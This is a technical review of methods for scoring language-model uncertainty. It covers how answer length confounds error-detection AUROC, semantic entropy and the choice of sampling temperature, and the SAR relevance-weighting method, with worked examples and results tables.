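Apart from length itself, TokUR loses the most AUROC when length is controlled. It does better than mean token entropy over all responses but much worse within the groups, which fits the ablation on math problems. Within the groups, P(True), TokUR and SentenceSAR all have lower AUROCs than mean token entropy for every model. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra computation behind these methods no longer helps once length is controlled. But P(True) and SentenceSAR were no better than mean token entropy on average even before the control. Semantic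 entropy, which needs ten sampled answers, has almost the same AUROC as mean token entropy.

The averages lose little because dividing by length has removed most of their upward trend. Semantic entropy also changes little, probably because Braun and colleagues computed it from the final answers, not the whole traces.

The paper's own score, U-Lens, multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of doubt taken from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning. This measure depends on how much more closely that state aligns with directions for words such as "unclear" and "doubtful" than with directions for words that express certainty. U-Lens has the highest AUROC within the groups for all three models.

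For Magistral, however, U-Lens's AUROC rises from 0.657 over all responses to 0.683 within length groups. Controlling for length can make a score look better as well as worse. This can happen when a score falls with length although errors become more common. Such a score ranks short correct and long wrong answers in the wrong order, and grouping by length leaves out most of those pairs. Over all responses, length alone had an AUROC of 0.678 for Magistral, so counting tokens would have detected that model's errors better than U-Lens did.

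Using ten groups lowers the score for length alone to 0.524, close to chance, while using the four wider groups that UMAS chose for multi-agent systems leaves it at 0.560.

Narrow groups contain few errors. Gemma 4 gets 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so each run has about 110 errors, an average of 11 per group and probably fewer in the groups with short responses. Braun and colleagues weight the groups by the number of responses, so the AUROC of a group with three errors counts as much as that of an equally large group with thirty. They reduce the resulting noise by averaging over three runs and four benchmarks.

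They also exclude responses that hit the token limit or contain no readable answer. For Qwen3.5 on Omni-MATH, this removes about 74 of 1,000 responses. If most of these were very long failed attempts, length would predict failure better over all attempts than the table shows. But a system that already rejects unfinished responses doesn't need an uncertainty score to find them.

### Adding filler to the reasoning

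Grouping can't show whether a score responds to length itself or to something that varies with it, so Braun and colleagues changed the length directly. They gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, and recorded its answers without any reasoning. They then filled the reasoning trace with a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and scored the same answers after it. At every length, they checked that each answer was still the model's most probable one, so the question, the answer and its correctness stayed fixed while the amount of irrelevant filler changed.

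Summed surprisal and TokUR rose as the filler grew, because every token adds a positive amount. Length-normalized surprisal, mean token entropy and averaged Self-Certainty moved toward the values for the counting sequence, which is easy to predict. Suppose, for example, that a 100-token trace has a total surprisal of 5.0. Adding 900 filler tokens with a surprisal of 0.001 each raises the sum to 5.9 but lowers the average from 0.05 to 0.0059.

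The filler hardly changed the probability of the first generated token. The doubt measure in U-Lens, which comes from a single position after the reasoning, changed modestly and then leveled off. This measure is one of two factors in U-Lens. The other is mean token entropy, which the filler dilutes, so the full score should also fall unless the doubt measure rises enough to compensate.

Braun and colleagues left semantic entropy and SentenceSAR out of this test because both need newly sampled answers, which could differ from the fixed one. They also left out P(True), which would have worked but needed another pass for every length. The test therefore covers only some of the scores in the table.

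The filler is also unlike an ordinary long trace. A count to 20,000 is almost perfectly predictable, whereas a model struggling with a problem tries alternatives and checks its work, and those steps contain uncertain tokens. The filler test shows that length alone can change a score, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of uncertain steps in real traces.

### Length when the image is bad

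VLM-UQBench tests uncertainty scores on models that take in images as well as text. In one of its tests, answer length separated questions with degraded images from questions with clean ones better than semantic entropy did.

A model might change the length of its answer because it describes what it can't make out or adds qualifications, in which case length would be a real sign of a problem with the input. But a model can still answer correctly from a degraded image or wrongly from a clean one. The result shows that length responds to image quality, but not that length is better than semantic entropy at finding wrong answers. It also shows that a score should beat length on this test before anyone credits it with detecting visual uncertainty.

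### What each control removes

These studies control for length in different ways, and the results answer different questions.

Stratifying by length, as Braun and colleagues and UMAS do, tests whether a score can rank answers of roughly equal length, though some of the length trend remains inside each group. Braun and colleagues call their method length matching, but strict matching would pair each wrong answer with a correct one of nearly the same length. That would remove more of the trend, but it would also drop answers without a partner. If nearly all of the longest traces are wrong, most of them would be dropped, and the result would apply only to lengths at which the model gives both right and wrong answers.

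*Regression* can keep the information in length if, as in the UMAS check, it measures how much a score improves on a prediction from length alone. This suits an operator who can count tokens with almost no compute and wants to know whether a score that takes more compute is worth adding. The comparison is reliable only if the length trend is fitted well, because a score can appear to help merely by correcting a poor fit. The plain residual method instead discards any information that length carries about correctness.

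Of these designs, only an *intervention*, such as the filler test, shows that length causes the score to change. It doesn't measure how well the score detects errors, since correctness never changes.

Stratifying by length, matching on length and subtracting the length trend can all remove real information about difficulty. In the example with 200 questions, controlling for length makes a perfect detector of hard questions look useless, although withholding the answers it flags would raise accuracy from 65% to 90%. In the regression, the same score would add no predictive information beyond length. A low result after a length control therefore means that a score adds little to a token count on that data, but the score may still measure something other than length.

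To tell whether a score detects difficulty or only counts tokens, a researcher needs comparisons in which difficulty and answer length don't rise together. One option is to sample many answers to each question and compare the right and wrong ones, which holds difficulty constant while length varies. A score that only detects hard questions would drop to chance, and so would a token counter unless wrong answers to the same question tend to be longer. Another option is to include hard questions with short answers, such as obscure facts, where a score that detects difficulty should still work but a token counter should not.

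For selective answering on a stable set of tasks, the AUROC over all answers is the relevant figure, because the operator benefits from anything that predicts errors, including length. The length-controlled AUROC matters more when the tasks may change, because a score that gets most of its accuracy from length may lose much of it on a new benchmark, as length itself did for all eight models in the transfer test.

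## Many wordings of one answer: semantic entropy and sampling temperature

Controlling for length doesn't help when two answers of the same length get different surprisals because of their wording. Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The method has three steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers from the model. Kuhn and colleagues mostly used ten.
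2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two mean the same thing, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ to get $P(c \mid x)$, and compute the entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The second step compares answers using *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two go into different groups. With a one-way test, a vague answer could join the same group as a precise one.

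A small classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa trained on MNLI, tests for entailment. It takes the question as input along with each answer. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand for each of their two datasets. The classifier was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage of text.

Because the classifier makes mistakes, it may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The groups can then depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in practice.

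### The same probabilities, with one meaning or four

Suppose that a model gives only four different answers to each of two questions, with these invented probabilities:

| Probability | Capital of France | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | "Paris" | "Sydney" |
| 0.30 | "It's Paris" | "Canberra" |
| 0.20 | "The capital is Paris" | "Melbourne" |
| 0.10 | "That would be Paris" | "Perth" |
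| **Predictive entropy** | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0 | 1.28 |

Predictive entropy is the same for both questions, although the model gives only one answer to the French question and four to the Australian one. Grouping by meaning puts every wording of the French answer in one group with probability 1, so the entropy falls to zero. The four Australian answers stay in separate groups, so their entropy doesn't change.

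Most questions fall between these extremes. The chain rule for entropy shows what grouping removes:

$$H(Y \mid x) = SE(x) + \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, H(Y \mid c, x)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Predictive entropy is 0.94 and semantic entropy is 0.33, so about two-thirds of the predictive entropy comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

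Like predictive entropy, semantic entropy is calculated per question, so every answer to the same question gets the same score. It is also zero if the model always answers "Sydney", even if the wording varies.

### How much grouping helped

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, Meta's family of open models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, against 0.802 for length-normalized predictive entropy. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. The gap widened as they drew more samples, but drawing more than ten brought no significant improvement.

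The correctness labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, which can penalize long answers. In a hand check of 200 answers, the labels agreed with human judgment on 96% of TriviaQA answers and 89% of CoQA answers, so they were probably accurate enough for the short answers in this test. The CoQA result is less robust, since semantic entropy's lead fell from 0.014 to 0.002 with exact matching. Kuhn and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for CoQA, where correct answers vary more in form. On TriviaQA, the lead stayed at 0.020 or more under all four correctness functions they tried.

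Counting the groups captures much of the signal without using token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the ten samples formed 3.89 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA, so the probabilities contributed more on CoQA.

They also tried a score that subtracts the probability of the second most likely string from that of the most likely one. It had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, for a 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA. When they read the answers, they found that the probability gap between two paraphrases was often about as large as the gap between two different answers.

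### Distortions that grouping leaves in place

Listing every possible answer would give the exact probability of each meaning, without distortion from length or wording. A sample of ten answers may miss most wordings of a meaning.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" half the time. The other half of the time it says Canberra, using one of 1,000 full sentences that each have a probability of 0.0005. The true semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Ten samples might contain "Sydney" five times and five different sentences about Canberra. The distinct sampled strings then have a total probability of 0.5 for Sydney and only 0.0025 for Canberra. There are several ways to turn this into an estimate:

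| Method | Estimated semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Rescale the two sums to add up to 1 | 0.03 |
| Average the groups' surprisals, as in Kuhn and colleagues' formula | 3.34 |
| Count the samples in each group (5 and 5) | 0.69 |

"Semantic Uncertainty" estimates semantic entropy from finite samples as $-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \ln P(C_i \mid x)$, where $|C|$ is the number of groups of answers with the same meaning. The paper describes this estimate as unbiased, but the formula gives every group the same weight regardless of its probability. For the paper's example with "Paris" and "London", the formula gives 1.20, while the semantic entropy is 0.33.

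Counting works here because it ignores string probabilities, which depend on sentence length. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) computes semantic entropy this way for medical questions. But counts from ten samples are coarse. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 is absent from all ten 60% of the time.

Length normalization causes a different problem because the normalized values do not add up like probabilities. For the two wordings of the Paris answer, they sum to 1.39, which would give the group a surprisal of −0.33. Surprisal cannot be negative, so the values need rescaling before their entropy can be calculated, and a meaning can then gain weight just by appearing in more wordings. Kuhn and colleagues use length normalization in some of their experiments. They interpret it as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer. It made a large difference on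 CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where most are very short.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to the probabilities of irrelevant tokens. They expect grouping to reduce this effect, since answers that differ only in unimportant words end up in the same group, but they did not test this. The SAR method tries to correct the problem with relevance weights, and replaces the yes-or-no entailment test with a graded similarity.

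Grouping is hardest when answers are long. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, semantic entropy was near chance on math problems for Llama 3.2 1B, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51 on three datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. They warn that these results are not directly comparable with those of their own method, because semantic entropy was designed for short answers to questions. Two long solutions that reach the same result probably rarely entail each other step by step. If every sample forms its own group, semantic entropy reduces to predictive entropy. Braun and colleagues avoided this by grouping only the final answers of their reasoning models.

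### The temperature for drawing samples

A method that compares samples works only if the samples differ when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40. At a sampling temperature of 1, ten samples all give the first answer only 0.6% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, this happens 84% of the time, and the model then looks certain.

Kuhn and colleagues varied the sampling temperature on TriviaQA and measured the diversity of the samples as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L overlap between pairs. Higher temperatures made the samples more diverse but less accurate. The AUROC of both semantic entropy and length-normalized entropy was highest at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

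A related test changed the sampling method instead. A version of beam search that samples its candidates reduced diversity from 0.490 to 0.258, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

On CoQA, the best temperature was again 0.5, but length-normalized entropy outperformed semantic entropy at high temperatures. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of the classifier's decisions at a temperature of 1.5. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the classifier was right only 61% of the time. A high temperature therefore also harms semantic entropy by making the grouping step fail.

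Sampling temperature also affects comparisons between methods. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for predictive entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues conclude would have made it a much weaker baseline. A new method run at 0.5 could look better than a baseline run at 1.0 even if the two were equally good at the same temperature.

Kuhn and colleagues found the value of 0.5 by comparing AUROCs on labelled questions, using OPT models without instruction tuning, so it is not a general recommendation. A model with more concentrated next-token distributions would probably need a higher temperature to produce equally diverse samples. Testoni and Calixto used 0.6 for their main results, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.8 when they sampled many solutions to the same problem.

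Lowering the temperature also changes the balance between meanings, because temperature acts on strings, not meanings. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.40 and expresses "Canberra" in three wordings with probability 0.20 each. The wordings differ at the first token, and every later token has probability 1.

| Temperature | Total for Sydney | Total for Canberra | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
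|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.68 |

The model answers Canberra more often than Sydney at a temperature of 1, but Sydney more often at 0.5, because "Sydney" is the most probable single string and a lower temperature favors it. Predictive entropy falls, but semantic entropy rises slightly because the two meanings are now closer to equally probable. Grouping the samples by meaning afterwards can't restore the original balance.

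### The temperature for computing probabilities

Software can compute surprisals at a different temperature from the one it used to draw the samples. For example, it might draw samples at 0.5 and compute their surprisals at 1.

An earlier example had a first token that was "Paris" with probability 0.60, "The" with 0.30 or "It" with 0.10. The average surprisal of this token depends on both temperatures:

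| | Surprisal computed at 1 | Surprisal computed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn at 1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Samples drawn at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Only 0.90 and 0.59 are entropies, because the temperatures match in those two cases. The other two figures average the surprisals from one distribution over samples from another. They may still work as uncertainty scores, but if a paper reports only "temperature 0.5", readers can't tell which of these quantities it used.

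Changing the scoring temperature can reverse the ranking of two fixed answers. Suppose one answer's score depends only on token A, which has a probability of 0.58, while 42 other tokens at that position have 0.01 each. The other answer's score depends only on token B, which has a probability of 0.60, while one alternative has the remaining 0.40.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B |
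|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

B leads slightly at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 A is almost certain and B is far behind. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates A's many weak rivals, while B's single strong rival keeps much of its probability. The odds of A against all its rivals are $58^{1/T}/42$, and the odds of B are $1.5^{1/T}$. These are equal at $T \approx 0.98$, so a small reduction from 1 reverses the order.

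The ranking of A and B by token entropy also reverses, and by a larger margin. At a temperature of 1, token entropy is 2.25 at A's position and 0.67 at B's. At 0.5, it is 0.11 at A's and 0.62 at B's.

Temperature scaling is commonly described as preserving predictions because it leaves the most probable class within a distribution unchanged. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always does this. But A and B come from different distributions, so temperature scaling can change their order. The monotonic recalibration curves described at the start cannot reorder answers, because they transform a finished score.

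A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, which makes it a natural standard for comparisons, but it won't necessarily give the best AUROC. A's 42 alternatives could be different guesses or rewordings of the same answer, and the correct ranking depends on which they are.

Someone who has recorded the complete next-token distribution at temperature $T$ can recover the original distribution by raising each probability to the power $T$ and rescaling. This is impossible if the software saved only the chosen token's probability, because the correction depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other tokens.

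### A higher temperature can lower the entropy of a sequence

At a single position, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy. Mattei and Loureiro derive this from a short formula. With $\beta = 1/T$ and $z$ for the logits,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is taken over the next-token distribution at that temperature. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy can only fall or stay the same as $\beta$ rises, which means as the temperature drops.

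The same is not true for sequences. Mattei and Loureiro give a counterexample with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. At a temperature of 1, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second token is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first is 1, but with probability only 0.01 if the first is 0.

The entropy of the pair is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second token given the first:

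| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the first token | Average entropy of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token's probabilities more even, which adds 0.018 to the entropy. But it also makes the model choose 0 more often, and after a 0 the second token is almost certain. This lowers the second token's average entropy by 0.042, so the total entropy falls. From 0.5 to 1, the total rises again because the second token becomes less predictable after a 0.

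The entropy of the sequence can fall as the temperature rises because standard software applies the temperature at each step separately. Applying it to the probabilities of whole sequences would prevent this, but that would require a sum over every possible sequence, which is infeasible for a language model.

The drop here is only about 2%, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters for real language models. A similar pattern could occur when a model chooses between guessing and saying "I don't know". If guessing is slightly more likely and can continue in many ways, while the refusal has a fixed wording, a higher temperature would produce more refusals and could reduce the variety of the outputs. Researchers therefore can't assume that sampling at a higher temperature will cover more of the possible answers.

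### Comparing 0.6 with 1.0 on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto measured how much sampling temperature affects semantic entropy. They ran ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven medical specialties. Each model wrote a free-form answer that included the letter of its chosen option. They drew ten answers per question, grouped them by option, and computed the entropy from the counts. The score doesn't use token probabilities, so the temperature can affect it only by changing which answers the model gives.

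Their main results used a temperature of 0.6. Repeating the experiments at 1.0 hardly changed the ranking of the models by accuracy or the AUROC and calibration of semantic entropy, except that DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, became less accurate and less well calibrated.

Several features of this test may have limited the effect of temperature. Grouping answers is much easier with four options than when judging entailment between free-form answers. Testoni and Calixto also used *nucleus sampling* with a cutoff of 0.9, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If they kept this cutoff at temperature 1.0, it would have excluded many of the improbable tokens that lead to nonsense. They shuffled the answer options before each sample, so a model influenced by the order of the options would give varying answers even at a very low temperature.

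At a sampling temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the worst expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of the ten models, 0.119, but also the highest AUROC, 0.898.

Long reasoning traces could explain the decline in accuracy and calibration, since they give the model more chances to choose a bad token at a higher temperature. But s1.1-32B, the other reasoning model in the study, also writes long traces, and Testoni and Calixto report no similar decline for it. They call the comparison exploratory and say that choosing a temperature for each model would require a separate validation set and a wider range of values.

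## Weighting tokens by relevance: the SAR method

Grouping answers by meaning reduces the effect of unimportant words only indirectly. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAR, a method that reduces this effect directly by weighting each token's surprisal by its relevance.

In one example from the SAR paper, the model is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". "Density" alone would be a full answer, but the word "of" has a very high surprisal, perhaps because the model would usually stop after "density".

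### Which tokens carry the surprisal

To measure how relevant a token is, Duan and colleagues delete it and check how much the meaning changes:

$$R_l = 1 - \big|\,g(x \cup y,\; x \cup y \setminus \{y_l\})\,\big|$$

Here $x \cup y$ is the prompt followed by the answer, and $g$ is a model that rates the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The SAR experiments used a version of the language model RoBERTa-large trained for this purpose. If removing the token barely changes the text's meaning, $g$ is close to 1 and the relevance is close to 0.

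They compared this relevance with the token's share of the sequence surprisal, $s_l / S(y \mid x)$, using ten answers sampled from OPT-13B for each CoQA question. They then sorted the tokens by relevance into ten bands of equal width and added up the shares in each band. Most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens accounted for most of the total.

Duan and colleagues added up the shares in each band instead of averaging them, so a band with many tokens gets a large total. Their result therefore doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token has a higher surprisal than a relevant one. If nine tokens in ten are irrelevant and each has half the surprisal of a relevant one, the irrelevant tokens still account for 82% of the total.

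A large share is also harmless if it is the same in every answer, because it then doesn't change the ranking. It distorts the ranking when it varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. In the earlier example, "The" had a surprisal of 1.20 in the true sentence about Paris and 0.51 in the false one about Sydney.

### TokenSAR

The token-level version of the method, *TokenSAR*, divides each relevance score by the total for the answer and uses the results as weights:

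$$w_l = \frac{R_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} R_m}, \qquad \text{TokenSAR}(y, x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l$$

The Paris and Sydney sentences had the same length and the same sequence surprisal, 1.41. This table adds invented similarity ratings and, for simplicity, uses the same ones for both sentences.

| Deleted token | Similarity | Relevance | Weight | Surprisal, Paris | Surprisal, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
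| "The" | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| "capital" | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| "of" | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The country | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| "is" | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The city | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.70 | 0.051 | 0.799 |
| **TokenSAR** | | | | **0.085** | **0.58** |

With these weights, the two sentences no longer tie. The false one scores almost seven times as high as the true one, because most of the weight falls on the city, and the model was unsure about Sydney but confident about Paris. Even with a weight of only 0.03, the word "The" contributes 0.036 to the true sentence's score, about as much as "Paris" does.

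TokenSAR doesn't change the score of the one-word answer "Paris", because a single token always has a weight of 1. The score is still the token's ordinary surprisal, 0.51. Sydney's score is 0.58, so TokenSAR ranks both true answers above the false one, but "Paris" is only slightly ahead. If the probability of starting with "Paris" had been 0.55 instead of 0.60, its surprisal would have been 0.60 and Sydney would have ranked above it. The two wordings of the true claim also still get very different scores, 0.51 and 0.085.

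### The effect of length on TokenSAR

Because the weights add up to 1, TokenSAR is a weighted average and doesn't grow with length. If every token has an expected surprisal of $h$ and the weights don't depend on the surprisals, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l s_l\Big] = h \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l = h$$

for an answer of any length. Without the division by total relevance, each extra token would add a positive amount again. Duan and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for normalizing, the other being that it makes tokens comparable across sentences.

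With equal weights of $1/L$, TokenSAR is exactly the length-normalized surprisal. In general, the two differ by a covariance, taken over the tokens of the answer:

$$\text{TokenSAR} = \frac{S}{L} + L \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

For both example sentences, $S/L$ is 0.235. The covariance term is −0.150 for Paris, where the high surprisal is on an unimportant word, and +0.347 for Sydney, where it is on the city's name. If relevance and surprisal are uncorrelated within an answer, the weighting does not change the score.

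Padding should also lower a relevance-weighted score less than it lowers a plain average. Adding six tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, halved the Sydney sentence's average surprisal from 0.24 to 0.12. If those six tokens together received 5% of the total weight, TokenSAR would fall only from 0.58 to 0.55.

### SentSAR and the combined score

The second part of the method compares whole answers. It is called *SentSAR*, and some papers, including the length comparison by Braun and colleagues, write it as SentenceSAR. It samples $K$ answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ and raises the probability of each answer according to how much the others resemble it:

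$$\text{SentSAR} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln\Big( P(y^{(j)} \mid x) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k \neq j} g(y^{(j)}, y^{(k)})\, P(y^{(k)} \mid x) \Big)$$

The constant $t$ controls how much the other answers count. It is called a temperature but has nothing to do with sampling temperature.

Suppose the two samples are "Paris", with probability 0.60, and "The capital of France is Paris", with probability 0.244, and the similarity model rates them 0.9. With $t = 1$, the short form gets 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.244 = 0.82 and the long form gets 0.244 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.78. The surprisal falls from 0.51 to 0.20 for the short form and from 1.41 to 0.24 for the long form, so the wording now makes little difference.

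Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other answers by 1,000. The two terms become −5.39 and −6.29. Negative values can still be ranked, but an answer's own probability now contributes almost nothing. The choice of $t$ made little difference in their test with OPT-13B on CoQA, where the full method had an AUROC of 0.753 with $t = 0.001$, 0.752 with $t = 1$ and 0.743 with $t = 10$.

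The graded similarity replaces semantic entropy's entailment test. Duan and colleagues checked that test by hand on 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens, and judged about 36.7% of its decisions undesirable. Kuhn and colleagues had found the test correct more than 90% of the time on short answers.

The full method, SAR, uses the SentSAR formula but replaces every probability $P(y \mid x)$ with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}(y,x)}$. This adds the relevance weights and removes the score's growth with length, which remains when SentSAR is used on its own.

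### Where the gain came from

Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters (Vicuna in two sizes, WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat) on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They sampled five answers per question and judged correctness by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested OPT and LLaMA models without instruction tuning, mostly on CoQA. The table's results for these pretrained models use a threshold of 0.3. Both columns show AUROCs averaged over eight combinations of model and dataset.

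| Score | Instruction-tuned models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

On the instruction-tuned models, token weighting beats unweighted predictive entropy by an average of only 0.003, with differences from −0.002 to +0.010 across the eight combinations. SentSAR beats unweighted entropy by 0.052, so nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing whole answers. Adding token weights to SentSAR lowers the average slightly and helps in only three of the eight combinations.

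On the pretrained models, by contrast, TokenSAR is well ahead of predictive entropy but only 0.003 ahead of the length-normalized version, so almost all of the gain comes from length normalization. For OPT-13B on CoQA, the setting in which Duan and colleagues found that irrelevant tokens carry most of the surprisal, relevance weighting raises the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.752. TokenSAR does roughly match the better of the two unweighted scores in every column, which neither of those scores does.

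The combination does help the pretrained models, for which SAR averages 0.742 and SentSAR 0.696. The gain could be due to the relevance weights or just to the length normalization that comes with them. Testing a version of SAR with equal weights would show which, but none of the paper's tables includes one.

The results also depend on the similarity model. For OPT-13B, the AUROC of SAR was 0.753 with RoBERTa-large as the similarity model, about 0.74 with two smaller models and 0.733 with OPT-13B itself. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.725, so replacing RoBERTa-large with OPT-13B removed more than half of SAR's lead.

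ROUGE-L marks many correct full-sentence answers as wrong, which favors scores that rise with length. Predictive entropy and SentSAR rise with length, while TokenSAR and SAR mostly do not, so the ROUGE-L labels may exaggerate SentSAR's lead over TokenSAR on the instruction-tuned models. Duan and colleagues also tried labels from a sentence-similarity model in the same family as the one SAR uses. If both models overrate the similarity of texts that share many words, the SAR score and the labels will contain the same errors.

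They also report results on medical exam questions, where SAR beats semantic entropy in four of five comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.047, and loses the fifth by 0.001. These results leave out predictive entropy that is not divided by length, although it was the strongest baseline on the other questions they gave to instruction-tuned models.

### Later tests of TokenSAR

Other researchers have since used TokenSAR as a baseline, and it hasn't done well. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six open models and three question sets, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each answer was correct. TokenSAR had a lower AUROC than perplexity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and tied in the other. The average deficit was 0.02.

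These are averages over the six models for two of the question sets. The first three scores need only one answer, and the others also use sampled answers.

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.753 | 0.873 |
| Perplexity | 0.721 | 0.872 |
| TokenSAR | 0.701 | 0.856 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.740 | 0.863 |
| SentSAR | 0.747 | 0.867 |
| SAR | 0.751 | 0.873 |

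SentSAR still scores higher than TokenSAR with a better correctness function, so comparing answers still helps. But the full method, which needs extra samples and a similarity model, only matches the plain probability of a single answer. On the third dataset, WebQuestions, sequence probability averaged 0.718, perplexity 0.689 and TokenSAR 0.663.

The prompts in this test asked for answers of a few words, which leaves few irrelevant tokens to remove. That explains why TokenSAR didn't gain much, but not why it lost. It may have lost because uneven weights make the score noisier. If token surprisals vary independently with equal variance, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over $1/\sum_l w_l^2$ tokens. For the weights in the Paris example, that is about two tokens instead of six, so concentrating the weight helps only if it falls on the right tokens.

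Relevance weights should matter more for longer outputs. Vashurin and colleagues included SAR in their LM-Polygraph benchmark, which covers question answering, math, translation and summarization. They grouped the outputs by length in characters and computed prediction-rejection ratios, using AlignScore to measure quality. The score in the last column is based only on word overlap between sampled answers, not on token probabilities.

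| Characters in the output | Perplexity | TokenSAR | SentSAR | SAR | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7–24 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 25–85 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 86–138 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

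TokenSAR either matches perplexity or scores at most 0.01 below it. The relevance weights make no measurable difference even in outputs of several hundred characters, which contain many irrelevant words.

SAR, however, does far better than SentSAR on long outputs, and the formula suggests why. Suppose SentSAR compares an answer with two others. The first has a different meaning (similarity 0.1) and a sequence surprisal of 40. The second has the same meaning (similarity 1) and a surprisal of 50. The second is so much less probable that it supplies only 0.05% of the support, so the similarity ratings hardly matter.

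SAR replaces those probabilities with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$. If the two TokenSAR values are 0.4 and 0.5, the paraphrase supplies 90% of the support. SAR then mostly measures how well the samples agree. In the last column of the table, simple word overlap does as well as SAR or better on all outputs above 24 characters, which fits this reading. Plain length normalization would also put the probabilities on a similar scale, so the result is not evidence that the relevance weights help.

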